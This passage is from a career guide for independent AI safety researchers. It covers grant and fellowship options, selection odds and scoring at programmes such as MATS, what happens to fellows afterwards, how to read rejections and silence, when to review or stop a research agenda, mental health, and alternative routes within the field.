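| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | Any time, with decisions about every three months | Up to six months' wait |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 | When a round is open | Small total |
| Manifund | Depends on the regrantor | Any time | Needs a regrantor's interest |
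| FAR.AI | Not stated | By nomination only | Needs an expert's support |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | When a round is open | Mostly institutional applicants |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits | Any time | Doesn't pay living costs |

### Whether organisations are scarcer than researchers

EA Funds thinks AI safety has too few organisations. It cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and that donors will direct much of the early money at AI. Only organisations that hire people and run projects could absorb that much money. According to EA Funds, the field has plenty of courses and fellowships for developing researchers, but much less help for people starting organisations. More people might try if they could get early funding quickly instead of fundraising for months with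 no certain income.

There are too few jobs for people who finish fellowships. MATS attributed some of its fellows' difficulties in 2024 to there being fewer positions than interested researchers.

Despite the shortage of organisations, not everyone without a job should found one. EA Funds itself says that good founders are hard to find. Parikh, by contrast, thinks the AI safety community most needs to get better at noticing important considerations that others underrate, then acting on them. An independent researcher with an unusual idea could help with that without hiring anybody.

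In practice, most independents have to decide how to describe their project to funders. Someone whose agenda has enough work for several people might present a first grant as a test of whether to build a team, much as Hobbhahn hoped that independents with good agendas would go on to mentor others. Someone who wants a year to work on a proof should say so, because if they invent an organisation to please the funder, evaluators will also judge their hiring plan, which is likely to be the weakest part of the application.

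### What fellowships give

A fellowship provides most of what an independent researcher would otherwise have to arrange. At Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, each fellow meets weekly with a mentor and with a research manager who helps with planning, obstacles and career decisions. About 25 other fellows work nearby on related problems. Strong projects can get an extension of up to six months, with funding, mentoring and office space. About 90% of those who applied for an extension in the cohort before summer 2026 received one.

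The extra months matter because nine or ten weeks are rarely enough to finish a project. MATS fellows said they had only just built momentum when the ten-week main programme ended in 2024. During the extension they saw their mentors less often and relied more on research managers. About 75% published a paper, a forum post or code.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni what they thought had helped their careers. MATS reports that 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three, with 75 mentions combined, all make a person easier for strangers to judge. Working alone on a grant can build the same skills, but it doesn't automatically produce a reference.

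SPAR is online, part-time and unpaid, so it suits people with a job or savings. The Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for people in supporting roles, pays $8,500 a month, according to New_ Public's *Bulletin Board*. Applications for early 2027 closed on 1 November.

### The odds and the hours

MATS made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, or 5.7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where the rest dropped out. The first screening, by a language model, passed 90% of applicants. Another 1,187 left before the third stage, mostly because of their scores. Mentors reviewed the remaining 804 and ranked 189. The 63 who were ranked but didn't get an offer went on a waiting list.

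Applicants could choose more than one research track. The offer rate was 6.4% for people who chose empirical research, 5.4% for technical governance, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. Because some applicants are counted in several tracks, these rates don't show that switching to empirical research improves anyone's chances.

For the empirical track, a language model graded applicants on several qualities, and MATS combined the grades like this:

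score = 0.50 × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

R is research skills, T is technical ability and S is soft skills. T is weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied R by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they were applying for, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant.

The multiplier makes a big difference. An applicant who gets 80 out of 100 for research, 68 for technical ability and 80 for soft skills would score 75.8 (40 + 23.8 + 12) with directly relevant experience, but 59.8 (24 + 23.8 + 12) with distant experience. If the applicant had 60 for machine-learning engineering, raising that to 100 would recover only 7 of the 16 lost points. Unfamiliar knowledge may help people find a neglected problem, as Wentworth advises, but it can lower their score here. The former accountant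 should probably complete a small project on AI models before applying, and choose mentors who study deception or auditing.

Some programmes are even more selective. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. SPAR is easier to get into, and accepted about 18% for autumn 2025, according to the blogger yeedrag.

| Programme | Hours | Paid | Result |
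|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Yes | No offer, despite reaching a work test |
| Astra | 17.5 | Yes | Offer, which yeedrag accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | No | Offer |
| MARS | 4 | Partly in person, unpaid | Rejected in the second round |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Yes | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Yes | Offer |
| CHAI | 3 | Yes | Still waiting |

That adds up to 63 hours for three offers. Most people would do worse, since yeedrag already had a first-author conference paper, an internship testing AI systems and two strong referees. Later applications take less time because the questions are similar. Astra also accepted the coding score and references from the MATS application. Pivotal has shortened its main form. It should take most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose.

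### Applying to several programmes

Suppose someone applies to three programmes that each accept 3% and two that each accept 18%. If the decisions are independent and the applicant is average, the chance of at least one offer is

1 − 0.97³ × 0.82² ≈ 39%

The two easier programmes contribute most of this, since they alone give a 33% chance. The three harder ones alone give about 9%.

Programmes' decisions are positively correlated because they look for similar things and often see the same CV and references. If they all ranked applicants identically, anyone good enough for the programme that accepts 3% of applicants would also get into the other two, and the chance of at least one offer would be only 18%.

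The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, if a fifth of applicants were strong, with an 11% chance at each hard programme and a 58% chance at each easier one, and everyone else had a 1% and an 8% chance, the average acceptance rates would still be 3% and 18%. A strong applicant would then have an 88% chance of at least one offer and anyone else an 18% chance, for an average of 32%. Applying to more programmes helps both groups, but you can't tell from the published acceptance rate which group you are in.

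### What happens to fellows afterwards

Many fellows become independent researchers. About five months after the 2024 MATS extension, 33% of the fellows who answered a survey were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate and 17% had found no work. Almost all fellows had hoped to join an existing organisation, and many wanted a job at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to get such a job and did. Some of the independent researchers were still looking for permanent jobs, so independent research was not always their first choice.

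These percentages come from 18 people, half of the 36 in the extension. The 33% is six people, and even if those who answered were typical, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 56%. The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Three of the 18 were unemployed, so the unemployment rate among all 36 could be anywhere from 8% (3 people) to 58% (21 people), depending on how many of the others were out of work. Neither extreme is likely, but someone who had been unemployed for five months might well have ignored a survey about career success.

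The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. Of the ten respondents from one early cohort, 70% had since published and 90% had received funding. Of the 33 from the two newest cohorts, about 36% had published and 21% had received funding. The newer fellows had had less time, so the lower rates don't show that later cohorts were worse or that funding had become scarcer. The survey's figures on employers are harder to believe. According to them, every respondent from the newest cohort worked at a leading AI company and 94% worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text gives much lower figures for safety organisations.

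Public profiles include people who would ignore a survey, although some profiles are out of date. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. The share who did one afterwards was 20.2% at ERA but 6.9% at MATS. A second fellowship could mean that three months wasn't long enough to change careers, or that the fellow couldn't find a job. An informal count found about 30 people, or 4.5%, working at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

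These figures don't measure how much difference the fellowships made. MATS chose 126 people from 2,203 partly because they already had research skills, and many of them would have done well anyway. A fair comparison needs similar people who didn't take part. MATS could start with the 63 applicants on the waiting list for summer 2026, because mentors thought them worth ranking. Comparing their careers in two years' time with those of fellows who narrowly got in would teach MATS more than another survey of alumni.

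### What a rejection shows

A single rejection from a very selective programme is weak evidence. In the example with strong and weaker applicants, someone has a 20% chance of being strong before applying. After a rejection from a programme that accepts 3%, the chance is still 18%. A rejection from one that accepts 18% lowers it to 10%. If all five programmes reject the person, it falls to

0.2 × 0.124 / (0.2 × 0.124 + 0.8 × 0.821) ≈ 4%

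where 0.124 and 0.821 are the chances that a strong and a weaker applicant receive no offers. Five rejections are therefore a good reason to change something before applying again. "Strong" here only means good at what these programmes select for, though. An applicant might be a capable researcher with a badly written CV, or a theorist applying for empirical projects.

The stage at which an applicant is rejected also matters. MATS's first screening passed nine out of ten people, so failing it suggests a serious problem with the application or the applicant's background. An applicant whom mentors ranked but didn't choose was among the top 9%, and should probably apply again. Standard rejection letters seldom make this distinction, and almost all encourage people to reapply. Some programmes send a different letter to applicants who came close, or give detailed feedback on a work test.

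Organisers also make mistakes. SPAR told yeedrag that every project had rejected the application, but two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised to hear this, and yeedrag got a place after asking. MATS rejected yeedrag despite a perfect coding score, although it had accepted people with much lower scores. ERA, which yeedrag believed accepted about 1% of applicants, offered yeedrag a place.

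Funders reject some good projects for reasons unrelated to their quality. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that 42 of 654 applicants received money. It says some of the others had great ideas that the evaluators couldn't investigate thoroughly enough, or couldn't support because of a conflict of interest or a lack of money. It also says a few were suffering from "LLM psychosis". They presumably believed in their ideas too, so a rejected applicant's confidence doesn't show that the project was good.

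A rejected applicant can't tell these cases apart without more information. Sending a short message to ask for the main reason takes little effort, even if many funders won't have time to answer. If the funder doesn't reply, the applicant can show the application to someone who has received a similar grant and ask where that person would have stopped reading.

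## Deciding whether to continue

Even an independent researcher who stops every failed project on time can spend years producing nothing that others need.

### A review every six or twelve months

One researcher became unsure which research was useful when a contract with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ended in September. As the researcher understood it, MIRI's position was that its own research was hard and terrible, but still the best option because nobody else's was on track to make AI safe. The researcher agreed with the first part and wanted to find out whether the second was true. The researcher planned to read, write and talk to people until the end of the month, then re-evaluate.

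When the date came, the decision seemed to need a little more thought, so the researcher carried on without setting a new date. Over the next two months they got less and less done, dreaded sitting down to work, and avoided people out of embarrassment.

The deadline didn't help because the researcher hadn't decided what to do if the question was still open when it passed. The researcher ended the impasse by giving up on choosing a research direction first and applying for whatever training was available. In January the researcher went to London for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering, and developed half-formed ideas into a project by explaining them to the other participants. An experienced researcher spent a weekend helping to build a first version. That summer the researcher got a job in AI security. The researcher thought luck had played a large part, but the case suggests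 that before a review you should write down what you'll do by default if you still can't decide.

Six months between reviews seems about right for someone who runs experiments or lives on short grants, and a year is fairer to a theorist. A review should come at least three months before the money runs out. The researcher with the invented probe could hold one in early May 2027, when the experiments are finished and there is still time to apply for a grant or a job. Hardly anyone will have seen the results by then, so this review can only cover how well the work went. In another review in January 2028, six months after publication, the researcher can check whether anybody has used the results.

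It helps to answer these questions in writing and go through them with someone who knows the subject:

1. **Which step towards a disaster would this work prevent?** One person who worked on interpretability had told others for months that it was worth doing. On finally trying to reason backwards from a catastrophe, this person couldn't connect the work to the threat.
2. **Who has used the work, and for what?** Write down names.
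3. **Is each attempt better than the last?**
4. **What is the best alternative you could actually get?** A job you haven't applied for doesn't count yet.
5. **How are your money, health and relationships?**

There is some evidence on the third question. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined repeated failures in three groups: scientists applying for American medical research grants, founders of start-ups, and terrorist organisations. Those who eventually succeeded had not made more attempts than those who never succeeded. But unlike the others, they took less and less time between attempts, and their second attempt was already better than their first.

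Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many parts, and people either reuse the best earlier version of a part or make a new one. People who draw on too few past attempts lose good versions and keep starting again, so they work just as hard without improving. The early improvement was not quite statistically significant for the grant applicants, the group of the three most like independent researchers. Research projects also vary so much in length that speed is hard to compare, so the quality of successive attempts is probably the better test.

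*I'm leaving AI alignment* describes something similar. The writer later regretted jumping between areas and starting from scratch each time, and thought that staying in one would have built up experience and relationships with its researchers.

### Ranking the signs that work is useful

A response is better evidence if it requires the other person to give something up and if poor work would rarely get it. The order below is a judgement based on these two criteria, and nobody has tested it.

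| Sign, from strongest to weakest | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds on the work | They are risking their own time on it | They may not have checked it |
| Someone replicates it | They thought it worth days or weeks | If the replication fails, the result may be wrong |
| Someone offers money or a job | They are giving up something scarce | They may like the person more than the work |
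| Someone argues with it in detail | They have read it closely | They may only want to stop others believing it |
| Someone cites it | They knew about it and found it relevant | They may have mentioned it only in passing |
| People upvote it | They liked something about it | They may have read only the title |
| People praise the effort | They want to be encouraging | They would say the same about poor work |

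Upvotes are weak evidence that work is useful, because an upvote takes a second and doesn't commit anyone to using the work. A popular introduction to a topic may get far more upvotes than a technical result that three people need. Praise for effort is even weaker evidence, because kind people give it most readily when they can't find anything to say about the result.

Praise for a person's qualifications can mislead in the same way. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a former software developer who took a master's degree in international affairs to move into AI policy. Government officials and doctoral students, who didn't have to spend a hiring budget to back up their praise, said things like "wow, you sound super-qualified". The developer then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to every organisation that had vacancies and was affiliated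 with a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews.

### What silence shows

Suppose readers ignore 60% of good posts by unknown authors and 90% of poor ones. A researcher who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the work is good publishes three posts, and nobody responds to any of them. If the three silences are independent,

P(good | three ignored) = (0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) = 0.108 / 0.4725 ≈ 23%

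The first ignored post lowers the belief to 40%, the second to 31% and the third to 23%. But the three silences are unlikely to be independent. If the same few people saw all three posts and never read unknown authors on this topic, the second and third silences add no evidence and the belief should stay at 40%. The right figure is probably between 23% and 40%. On the same assumptions, a serious response to a fourth post should raise the belief to 54%, even for someone who had dropped to 23%.

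Now suppose that an expert reads one post carefully and objects that the method can't support the conclusion. If experts raise such an objection to 80% of poor work and 10% of good work, the chance that the work is good falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

One detailed objection from an expert can be stronger evidence against a project than three ignored posts, but it is also more useful because the researcher can check it. If the expert overlooked a control experiment, the objection is much weaker. If the expert is right, the researcher knows what to fix. After three ignored posts, it makes more sense to ask one competent person to read the work carefully than to give up or write a fourth post for the same audience.

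### The hope of later recognition

Some researchers whose work gets no response hope that people will appreciate it later. This does happen. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that went almost unnoticed for years before their citations suddenly rose. They scored each of 22 million papers by comparing its citations with a straight line drawn from the year of publication to the year in which it received the most:

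B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations a paper received t years after publication, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. The sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of 0, and one that people ignore for a long time before its citations suddenly peak has a high B.

Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no clear gap between ordinary papers and extreme cases. But only 1% of papers scored above about 33. A paper with no citations in its first ten years and eight in its eleventh would score 36, so even this modest recognition would put it in the top 1%. The study also left out almost 13 million papers in the same database that had no citations, so an author whose paper nobody has cited has even less reason for hope than these figures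 suggest.

The 15 most extreme papers waited between 46 and 101 years to be rediscovered. Rediscovery often came from outside the original field. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) cites his earlier finding that a paper's probability of revival fell steeply the longer it had gone with hardly any citations.

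AI safety research usually has to influence how people build or govern AI before dangerous systems exist. If such systems might exist within ten years, recognition after 46 years would be too late. Even a five-year delay could make a method useless if it only works on today's models.

The hope is more reasonable if the author can name the event that would make people need the work. For example, a test for a behaviour that no current model shows might become valuable as soon as one does. The author can also try to get the work recognised sooner. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index, one of the papers Ke and colleagues discuss, became popular about 50 years later because of articles Garfield himself had since written. An author could send an old result to people in a neighbouring field, or rewrite it around a problem they already have, and then see whether anyone uses it before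 the next review.

### Time already spent

A sunk cost is money or time you can't get back. It shouldn't affect your decision about whether to continue, but it often does. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested 821 Americans in repeats of three older experiments. In one, participants imagined choosing between projects and were more likely to choose one they had already put time into. The original experiment had found this effect for money but not for time. In another, about theatre and concert tickets, time mattered less than money, as in the original. The choices were imaginary, so they can't show how strongly four years of real work would affect a researcher.

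What you learned in those years is a reason to continue if it makes the next year more productive, but the time you spent is not. One way to check which is motivating you is to imagine that a stranger gives you all your notes, code and contacts today. If you would then spend the next year on this research agenda, the past work is a good reason to continue; otherwise, you may be continuing only because the work is yours.

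People who can't decide may also be too cautious about change. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) invited people with a difficult decision to toss a virtual coin on a website, and collected more than 22,000 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. For important decisions, people whose coin came up in favour of a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to make one within two months than those whose coin came up against it. They were also happier on average after six months.

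The participants were not typical, and the six-month survey got only 8,159 responses. Levitt measured happiness, and somebody might be happier in another job while doing less for AI safety. But for a researcher who has been close to leaving for months, the result is a reason to worry less about regretting the decision to leave.

### Money, isolation and mental health

Choosing the savings level at which to stop is easier before money is low. Someone who needs $4,000 a month and expects to take four months to find a job should stop full-time research when savings fall to $16,000. Four months may be optimistic, since the developer who wanted to work in AI policy gave up, exhausted, about a year after a government internship ended.

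Isolation can make an independent researcher's funding run out sooner. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by a researcher who lived in southern Japan and didn't want to move, for family reasons. Paul Christiano funded nine months of the work, but two funds later rejected applications. The researcher thought this was partly because there was nobody who knew the work well and could persuade the fund managers. Joining an AI safety research camp might have helped, but the researcher couldn't find money for living expenses during it.

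There don't seem to be any good figures on the mental health of independent researchers. The nearest are from a 2026 survey of people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes. Spencer Greenberg's team ran the survey, and he discussed it with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Of the 60 to 110 people who answered each question, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% reported imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) and 59% reported some experience of burnout. These difficulties had led 45% to consider cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

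People who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true rates could be lower. One forum reader compared the results with surveys of early-career academics and found similar problems. This suggests that short contracts and competition for jobs may contribute as much as worry about a catastrophe. If so, a year's secure income might help an independent researcher more than advice about coping with existential risk.

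Doing something practical may help too. In Rodriguez's (2026) summary, some respondents became less anxious once they started concrete work. That would fit the experience of the researcher who left MIRI, who got stuck while thinking alone and recovered on a course with other people. But overwork can cause the same exhaustion, so a new project isn't always the answer.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* recommends keeping close relationships with people outside the field, who can notice when someone's reasoning or behaviour has become strange. An old friend may think both that the research matters and that you have become hard to talk to. Before each review, it helps to ask such a friend how you seem compared with a year ago. Anyone who is persistently unable to sleep, work or enjoy anything should see a doctor without waiting for the review. Poor health can be reason enough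 to stop, even if the research is going well.

### The case for persisting

Early failure doesn't necessarily predict later failure. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a large American medical research grant with those who narrowly won one. Over the next ten years, those who missed out but kept applying published about as many papers as the winners, and their papers had more influence. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

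Failure seems to have improved the work of those who stayed, although it is unclear how. Weaker scientists giving up after a rejection doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. A near miss did raise the chance of permanently disappearing from the grant system by about 12.6%, but the gap remained when Wang and colleagues removed the same share of winners, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers.

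These scientists had years of training, and reviewers had rated their proposals almost as highly as the ones that got funded. The closest equivalent for an independent researcher is a place on a fellowship's waiting list or a funder's specific suggestion to reapply. The study is much less encouraging for someone who has received a series of standard rejections.

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* objects to judging people after a year, because nobody can tell that soon how good an alignment researcher someone will become, and the person almost certainly hasn't tried every way to improve. This is a good reason not to conclude that you lack talent, but a less convincing one for spending a second year the same way. Someone who accepts the argument should be able to say what they will do differently, such as find a mentor or move to a problem that more people care about.

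Continuing can also make sense when success is unlikely. A 23% chance of solving an important problem may be worth more than a safe job that contributes little. But people who reason like this can justify continuing after any amount of bad news, so they should decide in advance how low the chance must fall before they stop.

### Ways out

People who stop doing independent research can still work in AI safety. *Where do AI safety fellows go* estimates that around 80% of former fellows still work in the field, mostly at nonprofits. The estimate is preliminary and based on public profiles, and former fellows probably have better connections than most independent researchers.

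Finished experiments and clean code help applicants for research and engineering jobs, but independent work may count for less in policy. The developer had sent regular summaries of AI safety research to an official, but had no good answer to an application question about the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. An example of a decision the summaries had influenced might have helped.

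A doctorate provides a supervisor and usually several years of income. Independent work can show a potential supervisor that the applicant can finish research without much help, and a collaborator may be able to write a reference. The drawback of a doctorate is the time it takes, especially for someone who expects dangerous AI systems soon.

Joining a small team may suit people whose ideas are good but whose projects stall. They can bring a well-defined question and pilot results, and leave the parts they are bad at to others. If the team isn't interested in the question, they should be prepared to drop it, because the team is probably hiring them for their skills.

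Field-building means helping other people do AI safety work, for example by running courses or fellowships, and operations covers jobs such as hiring and managing budgets. In 2024 one technical researcher moved abroad to help run a university AI safety group. A year later the researcher was managing hiring and programmes for a multimillion-dollar organisation, and thought the move had been at least ten times better than continuing research. Someone who has worked alone knows how projects go wrong without supervision, which is useful when managing other people's research. It isn't clear that these jobs are easier to get, though. Readers asked for figures and suggested that jobs that don't require a technical background might attract even more applicants.

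Finally, AI safety can become a hobby alongside a job. One researcher planned to go back to software, where it is obvious whether something works (*I'm leaving AI alignment*), but months later coordinated the applications for a research camp. A hobbyist can replicate one experiment over a few weekends, review a paper or help to run an event without having to persuade a funder that it is the start of a career.

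Before you leave, it is worth spending a week publishing the code and a short account of what you tried, what failed and which questions are still open.
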